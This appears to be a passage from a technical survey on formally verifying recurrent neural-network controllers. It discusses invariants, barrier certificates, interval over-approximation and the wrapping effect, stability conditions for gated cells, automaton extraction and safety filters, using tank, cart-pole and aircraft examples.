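The tank is either locked or free. After a signal, the network with the fading memory starts at the pair (locked, 1). Waiting leads to (locked, 0.99), then (locked, 0.9801), and eventually to a pair at which the gate allows a fill. Any invariant must contain all these pairs, so none can prove the network safe. If the network instead keeps its number unchanged while waiting and resets it to 0 after a drain, then (locked, 1) and (free, 0) form an invariant by themselves, and the gate never allows a fill at (locked, 1). The pairs matter because a set of tank states without the stored number could not distinguish these two networks.

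### Early methods for finding invariants

For plants that move in continuous time, the counterpart of an inductive invariant is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at most 0 on all initial states and positive on all unsafe ones. Wherever B equals 0, it must be decreasing along the system's motion. B therefore stays at most 0 on every run from an initial state, so no such run reaches an unsafe state.

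Tuncali and colleagues found such certificates in 2018 for their path-following car. Their program runs random simulations and uses linear programming to find a quadratic function that decreases along them. The solver dReal then searches for a state where the function fails to decrease. If dReal finds one, the program simulates from that state and looks for a better function. Once dReal finds none, the program picks a level curve of the function, here an ellipse, that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones, and dReal checks that it does.

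Tuncali and colleagues proved that a car starting within 1 unit of a straight path would stay within 5 units of it. The proofs covered controllers with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons. Average proof times ranged from 32 to 746 seconds, with 153 seconds for the largest network. None of the networks was recurrent. Tuncali and colleagues expected the approach to extend to recurrent controllers, though with harder solver queries, and left this for future work. The safety certificate would then have to take the hidden state as an input too, so for this car and a hidden state of 16 numbers, it would have 18 inputs instead of two.

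More recent work replaces the quadratic function with a small neural network, which can describe more complicated regions. However, a ReLU network has kinks where its slope is undefined, so the usual check that B decreases does not apply there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses this problem. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check by training on whole sets of states, so a certificate is valid once training converges. The certificates in its comparison of architectures had only five to ten hidden neurons.

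For recurrent networks without a plant, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, bounded the memory by a linear function of time. In their example, the network adds each input to its memory and replaces negative results with 0. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the task is to check whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for a number α such that the memory before step t is at most α(t − 1). With α = 3, the bound holds at the start because the memory is 0, and it keeps holding because each input adds at most 3. The output at step 5 is then at most 12 + 3 = 15. A single input of 3 would break the bound with α = 2, while α = 5 gives a valid bound that is too loose because it allows outputs up to 23. The tool therefore searches for α by repeatedly halving an interval.

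Each check covers one step of the network, with the time and the old memory as extra inputs, so its size does not depend on the number of steps. On six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, RnnVerify reported 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries as proved, in a median time of 5.4 seconds, and reached no conclusion on the rest. Tran and colleagues later found counterexamples to some of RnnVerify's answers on a smaller network, so some of the 1,919 reported proofs may be wrong.

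These invariants still need a time limit, because a line with a positive slope eventually exceeds any bound. Suppose a memory value starts at 0, and at every step it halves and then gains at most 2. It never exceeds 4, since half of 4, plus 2, is 4. But the tightest line of the form α(t − 1) has slope 2 and allows values up to 198 at step 100. Jacoby and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments, where the tool proved fewer queries over longer times because the bounds kept growing while the networks' values mostly did not.

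### The first algorithm for recurrent agents in a loop

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave the first sound algorithm for proving that a loop with a recurrent controller obeys a rule forever. The algorithm uses the set C of all safe plant states as a candidate invariant. It first computes a set containing every action the network could take after any sequence of observations from safe states. It then checks whether each of these actions, taken in any safe state, leads to a safe state. If so, a run that starts in C never leaves it.

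The check is coarse for two reasons. It combines every action with every safe state, even if the network takes that action only in some of them. It also requires every safe state to lead to another safe state in one step. A pole that leans just inside its limit and is falling outward is still safe, but no push can keep it inside the limit. The check therefore fails on any balancing task in which the safety rule limits only the angle. The three-page abstract reports no experiments.

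### Searching from both ends

The 2025 algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues searches in two ways at once for smaller invariants over pairs of plant state and hidden state.

The search for a minimal invariant starts with the initial pairs and computes which pairs the loop can reach after each step. If a step yields only pairs already found, the loop can reach nothing new, and the pairs collected so far form the smallest possible invariant. The search for a maximal invariant starts with all pairs in the state space and applies the loop to them repeatedly. If all the pairs that remain after some step obey the rule, every run obeys it from that step on, and only the earlier steps need checking. The algorithm stops if it finds a violation, and it returns "unknown" if neither search succeeds within a chosen number of steps.

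For example, a loop's whole state might be a number x between −8 and 8 that halves at every step and must stay at or below 7. If x starts between 0 and 6, it lies between 0 and 3 after one step. The initial set already contains these values, so the minimal search succeeds at once. If x starts between 4 and 6, the next ranges are 2 to 3, then 1 to 1.5, then 0.5 to 0.75. Every range is new, so the minimal search never ends. The maximal search still succeeds, because one step takes the full range to −4 to 4, where every value obeys the rule. If x never changes instead of halving, a start between 0 and 6 is already an invariant, so the minimal search succeeds immediately. The maximal search then stays at −8 to 8 forever.

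### Refuting "eventually" with a lasso

A counterexample to the claim that a loop eventually reaches a goal is an infinite run that never reaches it. Such a run can be described finitely if it returns to an earlier pair of plant state and hidden state, because the loop can then repeat the same steps forever. This kind of run is called a lasso because it consists of a stem followed by a circle. If wind or other disturbances affect the plant, a lasso in which they also repeat is still a counterexample, because the claim has to hold for every sequence of disturbances.

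A run can also miss the goal without ever repeating a state. Suppose a tank controller waits as long as its stored number is above zero, and multiplies the number by 0.99 each time it waits. It never drains the tank, but the number never repeats, so there is no lasso. An invariant can still prove that the controller never drains the tank, because the loop never leaves the set of pairs in which the tank is locked and the number is positive, and the controller does not drain in any of them.

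The methods therefore complement each other:

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually reaches the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Checking all runs up to k steps | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso | no use | can refute |
| Inductive invariant | can prove | can refute |

The lasso algorithm printed in the paper can wrongly report a lasso. It compares the set of states the loop can be in after t steps with the sets for earlier steps, and reports a lasso if two of them overlap. But the overlap may come from two different runs. For example, suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 5 and grows by 1 at every step. After one step it lies between 1 and 6, which overlaps with the initial range, yet every run eventually reaches 100. A correct search has to require that a single run visits the same state twice, as the paper's own definition of a lasso does.

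### Which unbounded properties were verified

Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on Cart Pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The controller receives the cart's position and the pole's angle θ, but no velocities. It must always keep θ ≤ ε and the cart within 1 unit of the centre. The researchers tried four values of ε between π/40 and π/10, and limited the search to nine steps and 10,000 seconds. As before, they replaced the true equations of motion with piecewise-linear approximations.

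A network with two recurrent layers of 16 units passed for all four values of ε, in 5 to 12 seconds each. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed for all four, and the search found each violation in at most 2.7 seconds and two steps. With a single layer of 32 units, the search found a minimal invariant for ε = π/40 in 41 seconds, took over two hours for π/20, and timed out for π/30 and π/10.

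The results for 32 units are inconsistent. A pole that always stays within π/40 also stays within the three looser limits, so the first proof covers all four cases. The minimal search does not use ε, so it should have stopped after the same three steps each time.

One of the proofs for the two-layer network is also puzzling, because it relies on a maximal invariant that requires the cart to be within 1 unit of the centre after at most nine steps from anywhere in the state space. The track extends 4.8 units on each side, but in the standard version of this benchmark nine steps last 0.18 seconds, in which a cart at rest can move only about 0.16 units. The search must have started from a smaller set than the algorithm prescribes, and the proof is valid only if no run can leave that set. The rule θ ≤ ε is also weaker than balancing, because it doesn't limit how far the pole can fall the other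 way. Someone should rerun these cases before relying on the verdicts, although the times suggest that the search is practical for small networks.

In another test, a pendulum started from an uncertain position and had to swing up eventually. Queries took between about half a minute and three minutes each for a network with ten recurrent units, which performed worst at the task. With 20 units, they took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. With two layers of ten, one query finished after 2.4 hours and three ran out of time. The searches covered at most 20 steps. A proof is reliable if every run reaches the top within those steps. A refutation is doubtful if the program compares sets as the printed algorithm does, because the range of starting positions makes accidental overlaps likely.

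### Why bounds grow over time

Exact searches become slow after a few steps, so many tools use over-approximations, whose errors can accumulate. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), this accumulation is why tools that follow reachable sets around the loop are limited to finite times. Zhang and Xu say it is also why invariant inference for RNNs can be inconclusive. Xie and Alanwar show that the errors' growth depends on how well the shape of the approximating set fits the network's update.

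Their clearest example has a memory of two numbers and an input x between −ε and ε:

h₁ ← 0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂ + 0.5x

h₂ ← −0.6h₁ + 0.6h₂ + 0.5x

Without the input, each step rotates the point (h₁, h₂) by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.6√2, or about 0.85. The true memory therefore always stays within 4.7ε of the origin.

Interval bounds enclose the memory in an upright square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the corners of the square stick out, and a new upright square has to be √2 times as wide to contain them. The step also shrinks everything by 0.85, so the square grows by a factor of 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2. After t steps, each interval extends to

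2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1)

on both sides of zero. With ε = 0.01, the true memory never gets further than 0.047 from the origin, but the intervals reach 0.13 after ten steps and 227 after fifty. This is known as the wrapping effect. A disk has no corners, so rotating it does not enlarge it, and a disk around the origin gives the bound of 4.7ε at every step.

The effect disappears if each entry of the memory is multiplied by its own factor between 0 and 1 and the factors do not depend on the memory. Each step then only shrinks and shifts the box, so its sides stay parallel to the axes. This holds for Mamba, for minGRU (a simplified GRU), and for the version of S4D, an older state space model, that uses real factors. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes lose no precision over time for these layers, provided the intervals for each step's factors and inputs are given. If an entry's factor is at most a and its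 input is at most U in size, an entry that starts within U/(1 − a) of zero stays within that range. For the memory that halves and gains at most 2, this gives the correct bound of 4.

LSTM and GRU cells mix the entries of the hidden state, often with both positive and negative weights. Interval arithmetic does not account for cancellation between the resulting terms and in effect replaces every weight with its absolute value, so the intervals can grow while the true set of states shrinks. In the earlier two-unit LSTM, the intervals end up at least 0.94 wide, although the true set of states shrinks in proportion to ε. More precise inputs only delay the problem, since each thousandfold reduction in ε adds roughly the same number of steps before the intervals reach half their final width.

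The same thing happened in LSTM and GRU networks that Xie and Alanwar trained to classify film reviews. On a typical review, the true effect of a disturbance shrank from word to word, while the intervals grew by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word. They also measured the largest change to a single word that the intervals could prove harmless. For a word 16 places before the end, this change was at most about 1/8,000 as large as for the last word. For words 128 or more places before the end, the intervals could not prove any change harmless. For Mamba, by contrast, the provably harmless change was 10 to 18 times larger for a word 1,024 places before the end than for the last word, because distant words matter less.

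Zonotopes, which are like hybrid zonotopes without the switches, track how entries depend on each other. On most reviews, large zonotopes still gave useful bounds at 128 words for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM. They delay the loss of precision in such cells, but nobody has shown that a set description of fixed size can prevent it indefinitely.

### What this means for the choice of architecture

A layer like those in Mamba or minGRU is a better choice than an LSTM or a standard GRU for bounding a controller's memory over runs of any length, because the theory adds no error from the recurrence itself. The error within each step is still large. For the film-review networks, the intervals were about 500 to 178,000 times as wide as the networks' actual sensitivity would suggest.

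Separate factors are enough for many rules. The tank rule needs one number, which the layer sets to 1 after a signal and to 0 after a drain, and otherwise multiplies by 1. More generally, Alsmann and Lange construct a diagonal model for any temporal-logic formula about finite words. The model reads the words backwards and needs no more than six bits per number.

In Mamba, however, the factors are always strictly less than 1. A Mamba layer can therefore only approximate the tank's memory, and without new signals the stored number fades, as in the network that fails after 69 waits. The layer can produce a factor as close to 1 as 0.999999, which postpones the failure to about 693,000 waits. Interval bounds follow this decay exactly, so an attempt to prove safety for unlimited time would correctly fail. The designer would have to make the sensor repeat its signal or add a component that holds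 its value without fading.

The plant can also reintroduce the wrapping effect. The position and velocity of a swinging pendulum, or of a car correcting its course, trace a spiral much like the rotating memory above. If a tool encloses the whole loop in a single box, the box can grow even when the network's memory alone would not make it grow. Xie and Alanwar tested only text classifiers, so the size of this effect in a closed loop is unknown. A contract proof avoids the problem because the plant proof can bound the sensor readings with an ellipse or another suitable shape. A box is then enough for the memory, as in the recurrent wind controller.

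## Building recurrent controllers that are easier to verify

Choosing a Mamba-style layer over an LSTM is one way to make a controller easier to verify. Designers can go further by keeping the weights in a range where the memory provably settles, replacing the network with a small automaton, or adding a filter that blocks unsafe commands before they reach the actuator.

### A memory that forgets where it started

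Bounds on a hidden state become loose when small differences may grow from step to step. In some networks they cannot. If two copies of such a network start with different hidden states and then receive nearly the same inputs, their hidden states end up nearly the same. Control theorists call this incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS. Bonassi and colleagues define it by the inequality

‖xₖᵃ − xₖᵇ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ᵃ − x₀ᵇ‖, k) + γ(maxₜ ‖uₜᵃ − uₜᵇ‖)

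Here xₖᵃ and xₖᵇ are the hidden states of the two copies after k steps, and uₜᵃ and uₜᵇ are their inputs. The function β shrinks to zero as k grows, and γ is zero if the inputs are identical. For a hidden state that halves at every step and then adds its input, β(r, k) = r/2ᵏ and γ(d) = 2d. A weaker property, input-to-state stability (ISS), guarantees only that bounded inputs keep the hidden state bounded.

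In *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022) proved a test for networks of the form x ← f(Ax + Bu), where f applies a function such as tanh or ReLU to each entry. The network is δISS if some diagonal matrix P with positive diagonal entries makes all eigenvalues of AᵀPA − P negative. Multiplying by A then reduces a weighted sum of the squared differences between two states, and f cannot raise the sum again because tanh and ReLU never enlarge the difference between two numbers. P has to be diagonal because f acts on each entry separately. If the sum included a mixed term such as (d₁ − d₂)², where d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the first two entries, f could raise the sum by shrinking d₂ from 1 to 0 while d₁ stays at 1.

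One of their examples has two hidden units:

x₁ ← f(0.4178x₁ − 0.8544x₂ + input)

x₂ ← f(0.8199x₁ + 0.3573x₂ + input)

D'Amico and colleagues use the weights 1.2122 and 1.2657 in P, which give a largest eigenvalue of −0.1135, so the network passes. Equal weights in P also work, because the network's weight matrix shortens every vector to at most 0.958 of its length. An older test, which replaces each network weight with its absolute value, fails here because the resulting matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.225 at every step. Interval bounds in effect make the same replacement, so they are also subject to the wrapping effect on this network.

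*Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper tests by also using the fact that functions like tanh never decrease. For example, a single unit might obey ẋ = −x + f(−5x + u). If we know only that the slope of f lies between −1 and 1, the difference between two trajectories with the same input might grow. But the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so with f = tanh the feedback only makes that difference shrink faster.

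### From a stable loop to a safe one

If the plant model also has the form x ← f(Ax + Bu), D'Amico and colleagues combine the plant and controller into one system of that form and apply the same test to it. The combined system can pass even if the plant alone is unstable. For example, suppose a plant's deviation from its target, p, follows p ← 1.2p + u, so it grows by 20% per step without control. The controller sends u = −0.7p + 0.3m and updates its memory by m ← tanh(0.5m + 0.4p). Substituting u gives p ← 0.5p + 0.3m. The matrix for the pair (m, p) shortens every vector to at most 0.86 of its length, so the combined system is stable.

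A stable loop can still be unsafe. A controller that halves the distance to a target level of 11 units at every step is perfectly stable, and it overflows a tank with its brim at 10. Even a safe target is not enough, because the loop may pass through an unsafe region on the way there. Consider

x₁ ← 0.5x₁ + 4x₂

x₂ ← 0.5x₂

Both numbers always tend to 0. But from the starting point (0, 1), x₁ takes the values 4, 4, 3 and 2 over the next four steps, so it immediately exceeds a limit of 3.5.

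Stability helps verification when it comes with explicit numbers. In the loop with the unstable plant, a pair (m, p) within 1 unit of the origin moves to within 0.86 units in one step, and a disturbance of up to 0.14 units cannot push it beyond 1. The disk of radius 1 is therefore an inductive invariant, and if the safety rule is |p| ≤ 1, a loop that starts in the disk always stays safe. A single simulation can also cover many starting points. Without disturbances, a run that starts within 0.2 units of the simulated one is within 0.2 × 0.86ᵏ units of it after k steps, so it is safe as long as the simulated run stays farther than that from the unsafe region.

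If the numbers are too loose for a proof, Bonassi and colleagues estimate the range of a stable network's outputs from samples. The tester draws starting states and input sequences at random, runs the network for a fixed number of steps, and finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains every output. With confidence 1 − b, a new run leaves this set with probability below ε if the number of samples is at least

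(2/ε)(ln(1/b) + 1)

For ε = b = 0.0005, that is 34,404 runs. Stability matters because it guarantees that the outputs have a bounded range to estimate.

### Conditions for gated cells

The fraction of old memory that a gated cell keeps at each step depends on the inputs, so the tests use the largest value each gate can reach. The table gives sufficient conditions for ISS when all inputs lie between −1 and 1. U stands for the recurrent weights that produce new content, F for the largest value of the gate that multiplies the old memory, and I and Z for the largest values of the LSTM's input and output gates.

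| Cell | Sufficient condition for ISS |
|---|---|
| LSTM | F + Z · I · ‖U‖ < 1 |
| GRU | F · ‖U‖ < 1 |
| Minimal gated unit | F · ‖U‖ < 1 |

The minimal gated unit has a single gate f. It updates its memory by h ← (1 − f)h + f·h̃, where the candidate h̃ is the tanh of a weighted sum of the input and f·h. It needs about two-thirds as many parameters as a GRU. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, proved that it is δISS if

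F + F²‖U‖ + ¼‖V‖(F‖U‖ + H + 1) < 1

where V contains the gate's recurrent weights and H is the largest value that the candidate can reach.

For example, one cell has a single unit, U = 0.5, an input weight of 0.5 in the candidate and weights of 0.2 in the gate. If the gate's constant term is 0, then F = 0.60, H = 0.76 and the left-hand side is 0.88, so the cell passes the test. Training usually starts with a constant term of 1, which raises F to 0.80 and the left-hand side to 1.23, so the cell fails.

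The second cell is nevertheless δISS. Its gate stays between 0.64 and 0.81, and calculating the slope of the update directly shows that differences shrink by at least a third at every step. The test does not detect this because it uses F to bound both the share of memory that the cell replaces, f, and the share that it keeps, 1 − f. These shares add up to 1, so they cannot both be large.

Ordinary training rarely produces weights that meet the δISS condition. De Carli and colleagues trained networks 30 times on data from a simulated chemical reactor without any measure to promote stability, and the weights never met the condition. With a penalty for violations, the weights met it during a median of 80% of the passes through the data. Starting from weights that already met it raised this figure to 85%. The program then kept the most accurate weights that met the condition.

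Constraining a network to be stable can make it considerably less accurate. On measurements from an electronic circuit, the stable minimal gated network had an error of 6.88 millivolts, almost two and a half times the 2.80 millivolts of a GRU trained without the constraint. De Carli and colleagues nevertheless call the loss marginal. A stable GRU did much worse, with an error of 24.38 millivolts.

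These networks predicted a plant's behaviour rather than controlling it. Bonassi and colleagues warn against forcing the model of an unstable plant to be stable, because the model may then be poor. This warning does not directly apply to controllers, since a stable controller can stabilise an unstable plant, as in the example with p and m.

### Stability built into the weights

Penalties make stable weights more likely, but the designer still has to test the result. A parameterisation that allows only stable weights makes the test unnecessary. For the memory m ← a·m + u, for instance, the training program can adjust a free number θ and set a = tanh(θ). The memory is then stable for every θ, because a always lies strictly between −1 and 1.

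Recurrent equilibrium networks extend this idea to large networks. Each one joins a linear system to a layer of nonlinear units. A formula turns any list of numbers into weights that make the network contracting, which means that the difference between two hidden states shrinks exponentially when the inputs are the same. The nonlinear units can depend on each other's outputs, so the outputs w appear on both sides of the equation w = σ(Dw + …), which a program has to solve at every step. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports that researchers have used contraction both to prove that such equations have a solution and to analyse the recurrent versions.

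Equilibrium layers slow down a controller because they require solving an equation at every step. In *R2DN*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) replaced the equilibrium layer with an ordinary deep network that never enlarges the difference between two inputs, and chose the linear part so that it shrinks such differences. A difference therefore shrinks each time it goes around the network's internal loop. Training and inference were up to ten times faster than with equilibrium networks, with similar performance on tasks that included feedback control.

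Both designs can also limit how strongly the output reacts to the input, which helps prove that the closed loop is stable. Suppose a change in the commands changes the plant's readings by at most twice as much. If the controller responds to a change in the readings by changing its commands less than half as much, every disturbance shrinks as it travels around the loop. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a recurrent equilibrium network for agile flight and relies on such a limit to keep the system stable when the model of the aircraft is inaccurate.

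### Why gates defeat a standard Lyapunov test

A Lyapunov function is a quantity like energy that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. For systems made of a linear part and simple nonlinear units, the Luré–Postnikov method builds one by adding a quadratic expression to the area under each unit's curve, ∫₀^q φ(s) ds, where q is the unit's input and φ(q) its output. Including these areas makes the test less strict than using a quadratic expression alone.

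Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, showed that this construction fails for GRU and LSTM cells. A gate multiplies two changing numbers, z and q, so its output is not a function of q alone. If both rise from 0 to 1 and z rises first, the area that builds up while q rises is ½. If q rises first, z is still 0 and the area is 0. Both orders end in the same state with different areas, so the area can't define an energy that depends only on the state. A given GRU may still be stable and may pass one of the stricter tests.

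Their replacement cell updates its memory by

h ← (1 − s)·h̃ + s·h

where s is a separate share for each entry that training chooses and that then stays fixed. A second gate remains, but the cell adds its output to the candidate's input instead of multiplying. The paper swaps the two shares between this definition and the matrix form used in the proof, so anyone who reuses the test has to check which version the trained network follows. In predicting how long jet engines would last, the cell had an average error of 20.65, compared with 19.41 for a GRU and 21.24 for an LSTM.

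Hilgert and Schwung's worked example is a boiler under conventional controllers whose commands are limited to between 0 and 1. A network with three hidden units acts as a soft sensor, estimating a quantity that no physical sensor measures. They combined the plant, controllers and network into one set of linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve. The solver reported a solution, and they concluded that the loop always returns to rest.

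That conclusion does not follow from the numbers as printed. The theorem covers every controller output between zero and the full requested command, including one that stays at zero. With zero output, one of the three quantities in the boiler model stays wherever it starts instead of returning to rest. The inequalities therefore cannot hold strictly, and the solver probably accepted a borderline solution within its tolerance of 0.00001.

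The method also requires a lot of computation for larger networks. The size of the inequalities grows with the square of the number of hidden units, so going from three units to 300 would multiply the number of entries by about 10,000. Hilgert and Schwung leave learned controllers to future work.

### What a forgetting memory cannot do

A δISS network cannot reliably obey the tank rule if there is no limit on how long the tank can stay idle. Suppose one history begins with `h` and continues with waits, while another consists only of waits. Their inputs are identical from the second letter on, so the two hidden states approach each other. The network has to ban filling after the first history but may allow it after the second, so after enough waits it would have to tell apart states that differ by less than any fixed margin.

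The network with the fading memory fails in this way after 69 waits. Forgetting helps after a power cut, because a restarted network gradually returns to the state it would have had without the cut, although it may still fill a full tank before then.

### Running an automaton instead of the network

A finite automaton can stay in the same state forever, so its memory need not fade. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2019), Koul, Greydanus and Fern turned trained recurrent controllers into such automata. They trained a small extra network that compresses the hidden state into a few numbers, rounds each to one of a few values, and reconstructs the hidden state from the result. A second network does the same for observations. The controller then has finitely many memory states, and a program can record which state follows which. For the video game Pong,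 three memory states and ten observations were enough for perfect play.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu added the proof in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020). Their plant is a finite model with known probabilities, and the controller only partly observes its state. They extract a finite-state controller from the network, combine it with the plant model, and calculate whether the result meets the specification. If it doesn't, they identify the critical states and either give the controller more memory or retrain the network for those states. In a 2021 version, they applied the method to plant models with up to millions of states.

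Model checking gives a definite answer to whether a rule can ever be broken. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an exhaustive search of a finite model's executions, which either confirms the specification or returns a run that violates it. An extracted controller with 30 states and a tank model with 12 have at most 360 joint states, so the search is trivial. The result holds for runs of any length.

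The network with the fading memory shows why the engineer must install the extracted automaton instead of the original network. Suppose the extraction rounds the stored number to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A wait turns 1 into 0.99, which is rounded back to 1, so the automaton never forgets the signal. It always obeys the tank rule, and a model checker can prove this. The original network still breaks the rule by filling the tank after 69 waits, so the proof does not apply to it.

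The search also reveals that the controller in this automaton fills or waits but never drains, so it waits forever after the first `h`. Checking a deadline for the drain would expose this flaw, and the engineer could then add a drain or retrain the network.

Installing the automaton also removes the main doubt about the surrogates that L* learns from a classifier, because the proof is about the automaton itself. A mismatch with the network can now affect only the controller's performance, so the engineer has to measure that performance again.

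For a plant with real-valued readings, both the controller and the plant model need finitely many states. The model can, for example, divide the water level into ranges, with transitions from each range to every range the water might reach in one step. Narrower ranges reduce false alarms caused by behaviour that is impossible in the real plant, but they increase the number of states.

An engineer could also skip the network and generate a controller directly from the specification, a process called formal synthesis. Manganaris and colleagues describe the resulting controllers as correct by construction. The network is useful when direct synthesis is too slow, as it often is for large plants that the controller can only partly observe. Training then provides a guess at what the controller should remember, and the model checker has to check only one candidate.

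### A filter in front of the valve

An engineer can keep the network and put a filter between it and the actuator. At each step, the filter passes on the network's action if it is safe and substitutes a safe action if it is not. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a filter a shield.

For the tank, the filter can be the three-state automaton from the specification. Before each command, it looks up where the proposed action would lead, and it substitutes a drain if the answer is Violated. Suppose the sensor fires once and the network with the fading memory proposes the actions:

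| Step | Reading | Number stored by the network | Proposal | Filter's state | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `h` | 1 | wait | Locked | wait |
| 2 | silence | 0.99 | wait | Locked | wait |
| 69 | silence | 0.505 | wait | Locked | wait |
| 70 | silence | 0.4998 | fill | Locked | drain |

Both premises of the inheritance argument hold by construction. Let L(F) be the set of histories that the filter permits. Every run of S is in L(F), because the valves receive commands only from the filter. Every history in L(F) is also in L(A), because the filter contains the automaton A and never lets it enter the Violated state. Therefore Runs(S) ⊆ L(F) ⊆ L(A) for any network weights, provided that the valves carry out their commands and the filter's records are correct.

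The filter can replace actions as well as block them, so it can also enforce deadlines. To guarantee a drain within ten steps of every `h`, it counts the steps and sends the drain itself at the last opportunity.

### What the filter costs

This filter always has a safe substitute because the tank rule permits draining in every state. With a rule that limits the water level, there may be no safe substitute. Suppose that rain adds up to 2 units per step, draining removes 1, and the tank overflows above 10. At level 10, the water may rise to 11 even if the tank drains, so the filter must keep the water below 10. At level 9, the water may rise to 10 despite draining, so level 9 is unsafe too. The same reasoning rules out every lower level, including an empty tank, so no filter can guarantee that this tank won't overflow.

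With a drain that removes 2 units, a safe action exists at every level. If a fill adds 3 units, the filter can allow filling at levels up to 5 and waiting at levels up to 8, but must drain at levels 9 and 10. In general, the filter needs a set of safe states in which some action always keeps the system within the set, whatever the disturbances. This set is the controllable part that Ramadge and Wonham compute for finite plants. For the following car, it consists of the states in which full braking can still prevent a crash. A filter that checked only whether the next step ends in a collision would intervene too late.

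The filter depends on its plant model. If someone installs a pump that adds 5 units per fill, a filter that uses the old numbers still allows a fill at level 5, and with 2 units of rain the water reaches 12.

The filter also changes the control loop around the network. At step 70 in the table, the network proposed filling the tank, but the filter drained it instead. If the network updates its memory as though the fill had happened, its later proposals may be poor, so it should receive the action that the filter sent. Training the network with the filter in place exposes it to such overrides. A stability proof for the original loop no longer applies once the filter starts changing commands. The system may, for example, switch back and forth at the edge of the permitted region.

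Checking the network is still useful when a filter guarantees safety. If every action the network proposes obeys the rule, the filter never intervenes, and the tank runs as the designer intended. If the check fails, the counterexample shows a history that makes the filter intervene.

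## From a verified model to a deployed machine

A filter makes the network's mistakes harmless only if the plant model, the sensor readings and the processor behave as the filter's designer assumed. A proof about a recurrent controller depends on the same assumptions, and on an assumption about where the hidden state starts. Real machines violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Engineers can often measure the violation and account for it in the proof, but this reduces the safety margin.

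### Errors in the plant model

Verification tools work best on simple equations, so designers simplify the plant. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) includes a pole on a cart among its benchmarks for testing such tools. The benchmark's equations replace sin θ with θ, the small-angle approximation. The pole may lean up to 0.5236 radians (30 degrees), where the sine is 0.5, so the approximation is almost 5% too large there. Gravity contributes 28.58θ to the pole's angular acceleration in this model, so the error in that term is about 0.67 radians per second squared at 30 degrees, but less than 0.04 within the starting range of 0.2 radians.

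This error is on the safe side, because the model's pole falls faster than a real one. But the approximation also replaces cos θ with 1, which overstates the effect of a push on the pole by roughly 15% at 30 degrees. A controller that barely keeps the pole from falling in the model may therefore be too weak in reality.

The usual remedy is to treat the model's error as a disturbance of limited size. In the wind controller's proof, suppose the car's position after each step can differ from the model's prediction by up to δ. The error enters the proof twice, because the proof works out the car's current drift from its last movement, which has an error of its own. The bound on the next position becomes

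0.5 + 0.25 + r + 1 + 2δ

where r is the largest error in the network's output, and the total must not exceed 3. The contract lets r come arbitrarily close to 1.25, which leaves nothing for δ. The recurrent version with a = 0.1 keeps r within 0.65, so its proof still works if δ is at most 0.3.

The engineer must justify the limit on δ. If the network approximates known equations, as in the pendulum test of Akintunde and colleagues, a solver can in principle bound the difference between the two over the whole region. If the network learned from measurements of a physical plant, the engineer knows the error only at the measured points. Suppose the points are 0.1 metres apart and the errors there are at most 0.05. If the error can change by at most 0.4 per metre, it is at most 0.07 between the points. The engineer cannot get the figure of 0.4 from the measurements alone and must derive it from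 knowledge of the physics.

A controller meant for many machines needs a proof that covers all of them. Eschmann and colleagues trained their quadrotor network on 1,000 simulated aircraft whose maximum thrust was between 1.5 and 5 times their weight. A verifier could treat such quantities as extra state variables that start anywhere in their range and never change. A proof over that range would not cover one simulated aircraft in their tests, whose thrust-to-weight ratio was about 12. The network kept that aircraft stable, though with a substantial error in height.

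### Estimates that are wrong

The wind proof also assumed that the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Nobody knows such a limit in advance for a camera whose images go through a neural network. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) took the limits from data and then searched for the worst errors within them.

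Their method, RoVer-CoRe, combines the sensor, the estimator and the controller into one block. The controller receives x + e instead of the true state x, where e is any error within the limits. For each starting state, the method computes

V = the smallest value of l(x) along the run, under the worst sequence of errors

where l(x) is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failed ones. The system is safe from every starting state with V above zero. The computation works backwards from the end of the run, so it doesn't have to try the error sequences one by one.

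In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line. A network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and set limits that contained a chosen share of them. They could prove safety over 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7%, the controller was no longer safe, but it was safe with other settings of its two gains.

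The 99.68% figure is the probability that the error in a single estimate is within the limits, not the probability that a whole taxi run is safe. If the camera delivers ten estimates per second and the errors are independent, almost half of all 20-second runs contain at least one error outside the limits. Most of these runs would probably still be safe, because the proof allows for the worst possible errors at every moment, and real errors are rarely that bad throughout a run. But the limits come from simulated images, and a real camera may give less accurate estimates in rain or glare.

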